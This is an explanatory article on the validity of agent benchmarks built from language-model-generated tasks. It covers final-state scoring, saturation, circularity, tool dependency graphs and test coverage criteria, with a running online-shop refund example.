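# Validity of agent benchmarks whose tasks are generated by language models

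## What generated agent benchmarks are and what it means for them to be valid

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent gets things done by operating software. People wrote nearly all of these tasks by hand until recently, but language models now write many of them. The model that writes a task often also supplies the recorded solution and helps check the task's quality. This makes tests cheap to produce, but the scores may partly measure the tendencies of the model that wrote the test.

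An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function with named inputs and an output, such as a flight search. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), writes a single call as Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′). The agent calls tool d with inputs u while the environment (the database, files or website that the tools act on) is in state s. The call returns feedback f and leaves the environment in state s′, which may be the same as s. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far, and continues until it decides to stop.

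### A shop with five tools

Take a small online shop whose support agent has five tools:

- `find_customer` takes an email address and returns a customer number.
- `list_orders` takes a customer number and returns that customer's order numbers.
- `get_order` takes an order number and returns the item, the price and the status.
- `cancel_order` takes an order number and cancels the order.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and records a refund.

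Each task in the benchmark consists of a starting state, a request and a way to check success. Suppose the shop's database holds a customer, Dana, with two orders, a lamp that has arrived and a $39 kettle that has not shipped. Dana gives her email address and asks the shop to cancel the kettle and return her money. The gold sequence is the ordered list of tool calls that the benchmark records as a correct solution. Here it uses all five tools in the order above. Running it on the starting database produces an end state in which the kettle order is cancelled, a $39 refund is on record and nothing else has changed.

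A benchmark can use that end state as the answer key for the agent's result. Other benchmarks use the gold sequence itself, or a written description of what the agent should do. Scoring by the end state alone is called a final-state check. The τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks works this way because many different paths can be correct, as *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains. An agent that opens the lamp order first and then finds the kettle still passes, while one that refunds $93 fails.

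The check misses some problems, including inefficiency and poor interaction, as Keren and colleagues point out. An agent that takes forty calls and promises Dana her money by tomorrow still passes. The problem is worse for requests that don't change the database. If Dana only asks whether her kettle has shipped, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the right state, so a task like that needs a different answer key.

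### Why builders turned to generated tasks

Someone has to write Dana's request, fill the database, work out the right calls and make sure the request leads to them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI and heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000. Their interviewees build tasks mainly for training agents, but benchmarks use the same kind of task. One founder said that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding them. Keren and colleagues generated, hardened and checked their tasks for about $2.50 each. That figure covers running the pipeline in customer-service environments that other people had already built and excludes the researchers' time, so it is not fully comparable with the interviewees' prices. But $200 is 80 times $2.50, so even a large correction would leave the generated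 tasks cheaper.

Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 of a benchmark, with 89 hand-made tasks in a computer terminal, on which the best agents scored under 65%. By the time version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench's team wrote harder tasks on which it scored only 33.8%. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is already 67.2%, although version 4.0 has different tasks and more generous time limits, so part of that rise may come from changes to the test. Scores are even higher in customer service. τ²-Bench came out in June 2025, according to its first author, Barres, and Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists a top score of 99.1% on its telecom tasks.

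*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the best result observed. It uses the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap below about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high. By that measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

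The estimate that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items in place of the number itself. On a 400-item benchmark with top scores around 90%, those scores can then be more than five points apart and still count as saturated, while the ordinary formula would set the limit at little more than one point. When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed (a correlation of 0.92). So some benchmarks have clearly lost more of their power to separate models than others, even though the number that count as saturated is uncertain. There is also no evidence yet that generated tasks take longer to saturate, because the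 fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample show little saturation but are also young.

Finer scoring can also reduce saturation, without fresh tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to pass/fail scoring. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that the tests had reduced to a pass or fail. Finer scoring works well where a task yields a speed or a contest score. It helps less with tasks like Dana's kettle order, which the agent either cancels or doesn't, and most of the generating pipelines produce tasks of this kind.

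### How a generated task comes about

Pipelines differ in detail, but most follow roughly this course:

1. The builder collects the tools, with their names, inputs, outputs and descriptions.
2. A model or a program maps how they depend on each other. `list_orders` needs a customer number and `find_customer` returns one, so an arrow runs from `find_customer` to `list_orders`. The result is a tool dependency graph, as in TaskBench, an early benchmark of this kind.
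3. A program draws a tool sequence from the map, say the five calls of the gold sequence above.
4. A language model, the generator, receives the sequence and invents everything else: Dana, her two orders, the wording of her request.
5. A verifier tests the result. It may be a program that runs the gold sequence to see whether it executes, or a model that tries to solve the task.
6. The builder filters out tasks that fail, and often those that are too easy or too much alike. Some pipelines also make the survivors harder.
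7. Agents attempt what is left. In conversational benchmarks a further language model plays Dana. This simulated user has instructions about what she wants and knows, and it answers the agent's questions.

TASTE, a method by Keren and colleagues, learns from examples which tools plausibly follow which, while other methods draw a graph. The IntellAgent pipeline connects a company's policy rules instead of its tools.

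Solution-first generation means choosing the sequence of calls before writing the request. A human author usually writes Dana's message first and then derives the calls. Starting with the solution gives the builder a draft of the answer key with little extra work, and lets them decide which combinations of tools the benchmark will test. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the request will require that sequence. If Dana's message includes her order number, `find_customer` and `list_orders` become unnecessary. If it doesn't mention the money, an agent that only cancels the order will fail even though it did what she asked.

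### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 generated shop tasks. One may conclude that it solved 80 of these tasks, that it would solve about 80% of further tasks from the same pipeline, that it can handle a shop's support inbox, or that it is good at planning. Each conclusion needs different evidence. The first requires only that the answer keys are right. The last is about what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly.

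*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is meant to measure. It reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, carried out with 29 experts. Models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and 47.5% included synthetic examples added to enlarge the set. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they should, 31.2% were compared with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The sample stops in 2024 and covers benchmarks of every kind, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review is good evidence that benchmark builders across the field often skip validation, but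 it doesn't show whether generated agent benchmarks are better or worse than the rest.

For those benchmarks it helps to take the step from score to conclusion apart into four questions.

One part of validity is whether each task is correct. Keren and colleagues require that an agent can get from the starting state to the recorded end state while serving a user who follows the written instructions. The recorded end state must also be right. If a shop's policy forbids refunds on shipped orders but the recorded end state includes one, an agent that obeys the policy is marked as failing.

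*Does the set cover what its builders say it covers?* Coverage is the share of items on a stated list (tools, pairs of tools, policy rules) that at least one task exercises. It is easily confused with representativeness, which is how closely the mix of tasks matches the mix in actual use. A benchmark could exercise every workable pair of the shop's tools and still be unrepresentative, if most customers ask where their parcel is and few of the tasks do.

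*Does success require the ability in question?* Suppose the builders want to measure planning. If the simulated user recites the five steps in order, or if Dana has only one order and the agent never has to choose, the task is still correct and adds to coverage, but an agent can pass it without planning. An agent that has the ability can also fail for another reason, such as not following a required output format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific format.

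A valid benchmark's scores should agree with independent evidence. Psychologists expect two tests of the same ability to rank people similarly (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities to rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. The study left out multi-turn benchmarks to save computing, so the result does not transfer directly to agents. It is still a reason for caution about the most popular argument for a generated benchmark, that its ranking matches an established one, because strong models tend to be strong at most things and a matching ranking may reflect little else. Performance on actual work would be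 stronger evidence, and it can differ sharply from benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

### Three forms of circularity

All four questions are harder to answer when the test depends on the same kind of model it is meant to measure. This dependence is called circularity, and it takes three distinct forms.

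A model may write the tasks, which then reflect its assumptions about what customers ask for and how they phrase it, and any kind of request it doesn't generate is missing from the benchmark. A model may also write the answer key. If the shop keeps a $5 fee on cancellations and the model overlooks this, the key records a refund of $39, so an agent that makes the same mistake passes and one that follows the policy fails. Finally, a model may judge the quality of the benchmark, in which case the evidence that the tasks are realistic or consistent is another model's judgment.

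In TASTE, one model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which tool sequences were plausible, wrote the base tasks and acted as verifier. It also played the user in some runs and was one of the six agents tested. The environment computes the end state by running the calls, which limits Gemini-3-Flash's influence on the answers, but it still chose what went into those calls. These overlapping roles do not prove that the results are biased. Gemini-3-Flash did far worse on these tasks than on the human-written ones, though so did most of the other agents. Detecting self-bias, where a model earns extra points on a benchmark it generated, requires a separate measurement.

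*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) provides a case of the third form. Five models generated customer-service benchmarks and three models scored their quality, with GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet in both roles. Benchmarks by stronger models mostly got higher scores. Two findings offer some reassurance about these scores. Gemini-2-Flash, which had generated none of the benchmarks, ranked them in almost the same order, and the judges' scores correlated moderately to strongly with one human annotator's ratings of 50 tasks. But the hand-curated airline tasks of τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, scored in the same range as the benchmarks by two small Llama models. Koren and colleagues partly attribute this to format, since τ³-Bench typically records only the final outcome, while the generated tasks spell out the expected behaviour. That explanation may well be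 right, but it would also mean that such judges can give a benchmark a lower score because it isn't written the way a model would write it.

### The human-written alternative has errors too

Human-written tasks have flaws too, so they aren't a clean standard. On its *Benchmark* page for the airline part of the original τ-bench, HAL, a Princeton project that evaluates agents, lists answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, underspecified requests, and tasks made impossible by dates in the past. HAL now reports its main results on a cleaned subset. In τ²-Bench, Keren and colleagues count 8 of 50 airline tasks that later needed a changed action or a substantially rewritten instruction. Heavy review doesn't remove the problem. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had more than 100 contributors and reviewers, and every task went through several rounds of human and automated checks. For version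 4.0, the maintainers still repaired 19 of its 74 tasks and removed 8, two of them because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Benchmarks described as human-written can also involve language models. Terminal-Bench uses a language model as one of its reviewers, and one researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone can be sure that paid task writers are not using language models themselves.

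Human authors and language models both write flawed tasks, and comparing their error rates is not enough to decide which method is better. If ten human authors each misread the refund rule once, the ten bad tasks will probably be wrong in different ways. A generator that misreads the rule is likely to repeat the mistake in every refund task it writes, so the benchmark will consistently reward agents for the same misreading.

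## How tool dependency graphs are built and what they leave out

A wrong arrow in the tool dependency graph affects every task whose tool sequence uses it, much as a misread refund rule does. A graph of n tools has n × (n − 1) possible arrows, so the five-tool shop has 20. Builders have chosen which arrows to include by using a rule about data types, a rule that lets any tool follow any other, or a language model's judgement.

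### Matching outputs to inputs

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) draws an arrow between two tools wherever the output of one has the same type as an input of the other. This rule produced 225 arrows among 23 AI functions from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, such as translation and image captioning, and 449 among 40 multimedia tools, such as a video downloader and an audio splicer.

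A program can apply the rule quickly, but the result depends on how finely the builder divides the types. If the shop's types are "email address", "customer number", "order number" and "amount", the rule gives five arrows: from `find_customer` to `list_orders`, from `list_orders` to each of the three tools that take an order number, and from `get_order` to `issue_refund`, since a price can serve as an amount. If the types are only "text" and "number", it gives eleven. One extra arrow passes a customer number to `get_order` as an order number, and another passes "kettle" to `find_customer` as an email address.

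Neither version has an arrow from `cancel_order` to `issue_refund`, because `cancel_order` returns nothing that the refund tool could use. A program that follows the arrows stops at the cancellation, so it can never produce the gold sequence for Dana's request. The two calls are connected only by the changed state of the order and the shop's duty to return her money.

The types in TaskBench are coarse (mainly text, image, audio and video), so a link between tools can be wrong even when the types match, as a check by Shen and colleagues found. In one task, the user wants a livelier version of a short invitation and some videos that suit its mood. The recorded solution sends the sentiment analyser's output, instead of the invitation, to the tool that rewrites text. Both are text, so the types match. The check found faults in 18 of 148 sampled tasks (about 12%), and wrong links between tools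 were one of five kinds of fault. Human raters still found the tasks somewhat more natural when the generator was given the graph's arrows than when it was given only the tools.

### When any tool may follow any other

Type matching is of little use when tools don't pass data to each other. TaskBench's third set has 40 daily-life services, among them `book_hotel`, `send_sms` and `apply_for_passport`, which exist only as documentation. An arrow in this set's graph means that one service follows another in time. Shen and colleagues allowed a link between any two services, so the graph has 1,560 arrows.

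That number equals 40 × 39, so every tool has an arrow to every other tool. Booking a hotel can come before or after applying for a passport, for example. Because the graph rules out no ordering, a builder who ignored it and picked tools at random, in random order, would have the same set of sequences to choose from.

This may explain why GPT-4 scored 96.4 out of 100 for tools but only 42.0 for links on branching daily-life tasks, where a tool can follow several others or lead to several. In the benchmark, an agent writes a plan, and the plan's tools and links are each compared with the recorded ones. Each comparison gives an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's choices that are right with the share of the right choices it made. A link counts as right only if both ends match.

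Shen and colleagues interpret the general gap between the two scores as evidence that relationships between tools are harder to understand than the tools themselves. Another explanation, which is an inference and not theirs, is that the request often doesn't determine the recorded order. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel and text the details to the user's sister. The record may link each booking to the message, while the agent's plan links the flight to the hotel and the hotel to the message. The agent has chosen the right tools and its plan would work, but only one of its two links is in the record, so it scores 100 for tools and 50 for links.

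The other tool sets support this reading. With the type-matched tools, the link score doesn't fall when tasks branch. GPT-4 scored 55.7 on simple chains and 56.4 on branching tasks with the Hugging Face tools, and 69.3 and 71.6 with the multimedia tools. With the daily-life tools, its score fell from 83.5 to 42.0, and the scores of eight of the nine other models in the main comparison also dropped by about half or more. A chain is easy to describe with words like "first", "then" and "finally", but a branching order is harder to describe when it doesn't come from data passing between tools.

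The generator's instructions, reproduced in the appendix, also support this. They require that the request break down into the listed steps and that the steps agree with the arrows, but not that the request rule out other orders.

An experiment in the appendix measures the effect of showing the agent worked examples first, apparently with the daily-life tools. Two examples raised GPT-4's link score from 34.5 to 52.5, while its tool score barely moved (97.2 to 98.0). The older text-davinci-003 reached 72.4 on links, which means that many of the recorded links were recoverable. Two examples can't reveal the order behind a new request, but they can show an agent the benchmark's convention for recording order, so unfamiliarity with that convention probably accounted for part of the lost score. However, the experiment doesn't separate chains from branching tasks, and its GPT-4 figures are hard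 to reconcile with the link score of 80.5 that the main results give across all daily-life tasks. Undetermined order is still a good explanation for some of the gap, but these data don't show how much. Under either explanation, an agent's link score in this domain is poor evidence about its planning.

### Asking a model which tools depend on each other

A language model can read the tools' descriptions and notice that refunds follow cancellations. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, put the question one pair at a time: should there be an arrow from this tool to that one? They ignore the word the model would answer with and use its raw scores for "yes" and "no", here y and n, to compute a probability:

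p = e^(y/t) / (e^(y/t) + e^(n/t))

The constant t makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The pair gets an arrow if p reaches a chosen threshold. Guo and colleagues tested whether the method could recover TaskBench's three graphs. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are in the TaskBench graph, and recall is the share of TaskBench's arrows that the model reproduced.

| Tool set | Tools | Possible arrows | Arrows in the graph | Share of possible arrows | Precision | Recall |
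|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 506 | 225 | 44% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multimedia | 40 | 1,560 | 449 | 29% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Daily life | 40 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| UniToolBench's combined set | 197 | 38,612 | 13,137 | 34% | not reported | not reported |

The daily-life row has the best scores but is the least informative, because that graph contains every possible arrow. A model that predicted an arrow for every pair would get a perfect score on both measures (or a precision of 0.975, if the test also paired each tool with itself). The threshold for this graph was 0.02, so a pair got an arrow even if the model gave it only a 2% probability. Guo and colleagues credit the result to the data's consistent structure. The structure is consistent in that every tool is linked to every other, though they may have meant something else.

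In the other two rows, answering "yes" every time would give a precision of only about 0.44 and 0.29, so the model could clearly tell some linked tools from unlinked ones. It also missed about 56 of the 225 Hugging Face arrows and added about 40 that aren't in the TaskBench graph. Not all of these are mistakes, because the reference graph comes from the type-matching rule. A model loses recall if it leaves out the arrow that sends a sentiment label to the rewriting tool, even though leaving it out is reasonable. The figures show how well a model reproduces a mechanical rule, which is only loosely related to how well it recognises real dependencies.

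UniToolBench's own tasks come from the combined set of 197 tools, which has no reference graph and no accuracy figure. If the graph for this set had the same precision as the Hugging Face graph, about 2,500 of its 13,137 arrows would be wrong by the type-matching standard.

In *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's o4-mini to find whole chains of tools instead of checking pairs. They work with 250 tools on 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. They argue that inputs and outputs rarely match between unrelated services, so tasks that combine them tend to look artificially stitched together, and they chose servers whose tools belong together. Some chains are inherent in the tools, as when a search returns the identifier that a lookup needs. For others, o4-mini constructs a scenario that gives the steps a reason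 to follow each other.

People inspected the resulting tasks and the dependency analysis behind them, a check that most pipelines lack. Wang and colleagues later give the same analysis as a reference to the model that scores the agents, which by default is again o4-mini. That model scores, among other things, whether the agent respected the dependencies between tools. If o4-mini's analysis included a dependency that doesn't exist and the inspectors didn't catch it, an agent that sensibly works in another order may lose points.

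Other builders grade their arrows. In *Agent-World* (2026), a system for training agents, a model sorts the links between tools into three classes:

- A strong dependency, with weight 3, means that one tool cannot run without another's output.
- A weak dependency, with weight 2, means that the output is useful but the agent could get the information elsewhere.
- An independent link, with weight 1, joins tools that have nothing to do with each other.

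The independent links keep a program walking through the graph from reaching a dead end. The walk favours heavier links, but there can be many light ones. Suppose a tool has nine possible successors, one strongly dependent on it and eight independent. If the chance of each step is proportional to its weight, the walk follows the real dependency only 3 times in 11. A model prunes the finished sequence, which should remove some of the arbitrary steps. But *Agent-World* makes tasks harder partly by sampling more weak and independent links, so its harder tasks will tend to contain more steps that don't depend on each other.

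*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), another pipeline for training tasks, classifies arrows by the reason for them. A state dependency means that one tool must put the system into a certain condition before another can work, as logging in does. An information-flow arrow means that data passes from one tool to the next. A storyline arrow reflects only what users typically do, such as viewing an item and then adding it to a cart. This scheme can represent the arrow missing from Dana's case, since a refund that requires a cancelled order is a state dependency.

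A program then checks the shape of the graph. There must be exactly one starting tool, usually the login, every other tool must be reachable from it, and there can be no cycles. If the graph fails, the model has to redo it. These checks don't test whether each arrow represents a real dependency. Requiring every tool to be reachable may even encourage false arrows, because the model can connect an isolated tool by inventing a scenario that links it to another.

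### Asking a model what comes up together

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) uses a company's rules as the nodes of its graph, where other graphs use tools. A model extracts the rules from the instructions for the company's chatbot, then rates every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. Pairs with higher ratings appear together in tasks more often.

The tools' documentation shows whether `list_orders` needs a customer number, but only data from customers can show how often they raise two subjects at once. Levi and Kadar want the combinations to match real-world frequencies, but the ratings are the model's guesses, and they leave deriving the weights from actual conversations to future work. Their worked example starts from a rule about changing a flight booking. Picking the next rules at random leads to unrelated ones about refund times and cabin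 classes, while picking them by rating leads to another rule about changes and one about cancellations. The ratings do keep related rules together, which helps in writing believable tasks, but this isn't evidence that customers combine the subjects as often as the ratings suggest.

### False arrows and missing arrows

All these methods can draw false arrows or miss real ones, and the consequences differ. A false arrow joins tools that don't belong together, so the generator has to invent a reason for using them in that order. If the shop's graph has an arrow from `issue_refund` to `find_customer`, the generator may write a task in which Dana gets her $39 back and then asks the agent to look up her neighbour. One request in TaskBench starts from a sentence that praises a training video and asks for it to play faster. The agent has to analyse the sentence's sentiment, expand the text, find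 the video and change its speed. TaskBench lists this request as impractical.

Tasks like these waste effort and make a benchmark less representative, but a reviewer can at least notice them and a filter can remove them. Wang and colleagues, for instance, have o4-mini rate each task for solvability and practical use, then discard the tasks with low ratings.

If the graph lacks an arrow from `cancel_order` to `issue_refund`, the benchmark may contain many cancellations and many refunds but no chain in which one leads to the other. An agent that cancels orders without issuing the refunds due could then get a perfect score. Reviewers who read every task won't find the gap, because each task is fine on its own. Counting how many arrows the tasks exercise won't reveal it either, because the count covers only arrows already in the graph. To find the gap, the builder has to compare the graph with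 something outside it, such as records of what human support staff did.

A builder with good filters should therefore prefer too many arrows to too few, which means using a low threshold in the yes/no method. The daily-life graph is the extreme case because it connects every pair and leaves later steps to separate sensible orders from silly ones. If those steps rely on a language model, the builder has only moved the judgement to a later step.

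### What no arrow can express

Even a carefully drawn graph of tool names leaves out how many times each tool must be called and under what conditions. Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel everything that hasn't shipped yet and refund me." The agent has to look up the customer's orders, check the status of each, and cancel and refund only those that haven't shipped.

The number of calls now depends on how many orders she has, but a path through the graph has a fixed length. Some pipelines also forbid repeating a tool. Shen and colleagues tell their generator to use each tool only once per task, and the graphs of Sun and colleagues contain no route back to an earlier tool.

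The arrow from `get_order` to `cancel_order` is the same whether or not the order has shipped, even though the decision to cancel depends on what `get_order` returns. A request can still contain a condition, as in one faulty TaskBench task where the user wants articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of the ones not in English. The recorded solution is a fixed chain of search, sentiment analysis and translation. It omits the condition "not in English" and translates the result of the analysis instead of the articles.

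The same problem applies more broadly to state. A state dependency can record that login comes before cancellation, but not that an order can be cancelled only if its status is "not shipped". Sun and colleagues keep such conditions in a separate policy document, which lists for each tool what must be true before a call, who may make it and what it changes. A model then turns the document into the tools' code. The rules are therefore part of the environment but not of the graph that supplies the sequences.

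Calls can also fail. If the warehouse ships the kettle before the agent tries to cancel it, the cancellation returns an error and the agent should not issue the refund. A path from `cancel_order` to `issue_refund` has no branch for this case. Guo and colleagues assume that tools are always available and mention failures as a possible extension. TaskBench's daily-life services can't be called at all, so no call to them can fail.

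Finally, tool graphs cannot represent requests that the agent should refuse, because every path through a tool graph is a list of calls. The policy graph can, since a rule can be a prohibition. In one task from Levi and Kadar, a customer proves her identity to change her address and, partway through, asks about her husband's latest order. One of the two rules behind the task requires the agent to deny requests that concern other users.

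### Programs instead of paths

For loops and conditions, *Agent-World* supplements its graph with a second method, in which the recorded solution is a program. For Dana's request it could look like this:

```
customer = find_customer(email)
for order in list_orders(customer):
    details = get_order(order)
    if details.status == "not shipped":
        cancel_order(order)
        issue_refund(order, details.price)
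```

The program makes six calls for Dana's two orders. It would make 32 for a customer with ten unshipped orders, with no change to the text.

Given descriptions of the tools and the database, the model writes a complicated request that mentions neither. It then writes a Python program to solve the request, with loops, conditions or totals as needed, and runs it in an isolated environment. If the program crashes, the model repairs and reruns it. The finished program's output becomes the answer key. The model also writes a second program that checks an agent's answer and the state in which the agent leaves the database. A task is kept if a test agent passes this check in at least two of five attempts.

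This approach handles loops and conditions, and it includes state in both the solution and the check. It handles failed calls less well. Errors during the run lead to repairs to the program, so they tend to disappear from the solution when they could have become part of the task. Refusals also fit poorly because the model has to write a demanding request and then fulfil it, although a database check could in principle confirm that an agent was right to make no changes.

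The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the request, the solution and the check. A program that runs without errors can still be wrong. If the model leaves out the line about shipping status, the code above still runs, but it cancels Dana's lamp, which has already arrived. The second program may well contain the same oversight.

A builder who stops using the graph also loses a way to check coverage. Even a graph with flawed arrows gives a finite list of tool combinations, so the builder can check which ones at least one task uses. The programs a model might write can't be checked this way because there is no finite list of them.

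## Drawing tasks from the graph and what coverage can be guaranteed

A program draws tool sequences from the graph, and the builder has to decide which ones to draw and how many. Software testers make the same decision when they test a program against a diagram of its states, and they have standard coverage criteria for it. *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed, 2022) compares 14 of these criteria.

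### Counting what the tasks exercise

Suppose the builder draws the shop's graph by hand, with five arrows:

- `find_customer` → `list_orders`
- `list_orders` → `get_order`
- `get_order` → `cancel_order`
- `cancel_order` → `issue_refund`
- `get_order` → `issue_refund`

The last arrow allows refunds on orders that have already arrived. Each criterion defines a list of items from the graph, and a set of tasks meets the criterion when every item appears in at least one task.

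| Criterion | Items on the checklist | Items in the shop's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node coverage | Tools | 5 |
| Edge coverage | Arrows | 5 |
| Edge-pair coverage | Two arrows in a row | 4 |
| Prime path coverage | Paths that repeat no tool and are not part of a longer such path | 2 |
| All-path coverage | Paths of one or more arrows | 13 |

Testers also use N-switch coverage, which requires every run of N + 1 arrows. Edge coverage is N = 0 and edge-pair coverage is N = 1. All-path coverage includes all the others, but no finite set of tasks can meet it if the graph contains a cycle, because there are then infinitely many paths. *ToolVerse (2026)*, a pipeline for generating training tasks, removes cycles from its graph before drawing tasks from it. This makes the number of paths finite but rules out tasks in which the agent has to go back to an earlier tool.

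Keren and colleagues count tool n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tools. This is nearly the same as counting arrows and pairs of arrows, since an arrow is a 2-gram and a pair of arrows is a 3-gram, but a builder can count n-grams in any set of sequences without a graph. The number of distinct n-grams shows how varied the tasks are, but not which n-grams are missing.

Dana's request uses all five tools, so her task alone meets node coverage. It doesn't meet edge coverage, because it never goes straight from `get_order` to `issue_refund`. *Introduction to Software Testing*, by Ammann and Offutt, uses a graph of the same shape, with both a direct edge and a longer path between two nodes, to show why edge coverage is slightly stronger than node coverage.

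A second task covers what the first one missed. Omar's toaster arrived broken and he wants his money back, so the agent finds him, lists his orders, looks up the toaster and issues the refund. Together the two tasks cover all five arrows and all 13 paths, so no criterion in the table requires a third task.

But neither task tests a forbidden refund or a failed cancellation, two of the cases a path through a tool graph can't express. The coverage would also be the same if Dana and Omar had one order each, so it doesn't require a customer with two orders.

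This is partly because Rechtberger and colleagues define the criteria for graphs whose nodes are states of a system, where a failed cancellation could lead to a state of its own. In a tool graph, successful and failed cancellations are the same node. A builder can partly fix this by splitting `cancel_order` into two nodes, one for each outcome, and edge coverage will then require a task in which the cancellation fails. But the checklist grows quickly if the builder does this for every tool. Three outcomes for each of the five tools would give 15 nodes and up to 210 arrows.

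### How many tasks a guarantee takes

TaskBench's fully linked daily-life graph has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows, which gives 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 ordered chains of three different tools and about 2.2 million chains of four. A task with seven calls contains five chains of three consecutive tools, so covering every three-tool chain takes at least 11,856 tasks. At the $2.50 per task that Keren and colleagues spent, that would cost nearly $30,000. A large laboratory could afford this, but most of these benchmarks contain only 50 to a few hundred tasks.

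Edge coverage is a more realistic target. Suppose a program draws arrows at random, each with the same chance. One draw misses a particular arrow with probability 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of arrows, and m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^m. The expected share of arrows covered is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/N)^m

Making 1,560 random draws from 1,560 arrows would test about 63% of them and leave about 574 untested. Testing every arrow would take about 12,400 draws on average, since the last few are unlikely to be drawn by chance.

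A systematic method needs far fewer sequences. In this graph every tool has 39 arrows coming in and 39 going out, so there is a round trip that uses each arrow exactly once. A program can cut that trip into stretches of six arrows, which gives 260 sequences of seven calls that together cover all 1,560 arrows. The same number of random sequences of that length would cover about 63%. Most graphs aren't this balanced, but a program can still keep a list of uncovered arrows and steer each new sequence towards one of them until the list is empty. This guarantees that every arrow is covered in graphs with a few hundred or a few thousand arrows.

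Edge coverage only concerns steps that directly follow each other, so it can miss an agent that cancels Dana's kettle order, answers a question about her lamp and then forgets the refund. According to NIST, the US standards institute, reviews of failure reports show that failures involving a sequence of events generally depend on whether one event came before another, even if others came in between.

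*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) presents sets of tests designed for this situation, called sequence covering arrays. Every possible order of any t events appears in at least one test, whether or not the events are adjacent. The program generates many random tests, keeps the one that covers the most orders not yet covered, adds the same test in reverse, and repeats until every order is covered. For 40 events, 32 tests cover all 59,280 orders of three.

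The number is so small because each test contains all 40 events, but no customer asks for 40 services at once. If each task uses seven different tools, it covers only 35 ordered triples, and the minimum rises to 1,694 tasks, still about a seventh of what consecutive triples require.

Dependencies between steps cause more trouble. Kuhn and colleagues applied their method to a system in which an operator connects devices to a laptop, and 6 of the 12 tests were invalid because they ran a scan before opening the application. They repaired these by hand, and the tests exposed several errors that no pair of events could explain. But in the shop, where nearly every tool needs the output of another, most random orders would be invalid. The method works much better for independent services, such as booking a hotel and applying for a passport.

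### Why random walks leave gaps

Many pipelines use a random walk, in which a program starts at one tool, follows one of its arrows at random and continues from there. On the fully linked graph, this works about as well as drawing arrows uniformly, because every tool has the same number of arrows. Most graphs are less regular. A walk is equally likely to take each arrow leaving a tool, even if one leads to a single continuation and another to dozens, so some paths can be much more likely than others. In a small example from *Coverage-biased Random Exploration of Models* (Gaudel, Denise and colleagues, 2008), a three-step walk follows one path with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.03125.

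If a walk reaches an item with probability p, then m walks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. Fifty walks have about a 20% chance of missing the rarer path in this example, and it takes 95 walks to bring the chance below 5%. Gaudel and colleagues therefore judge a random method by the item it is least likely to reach.

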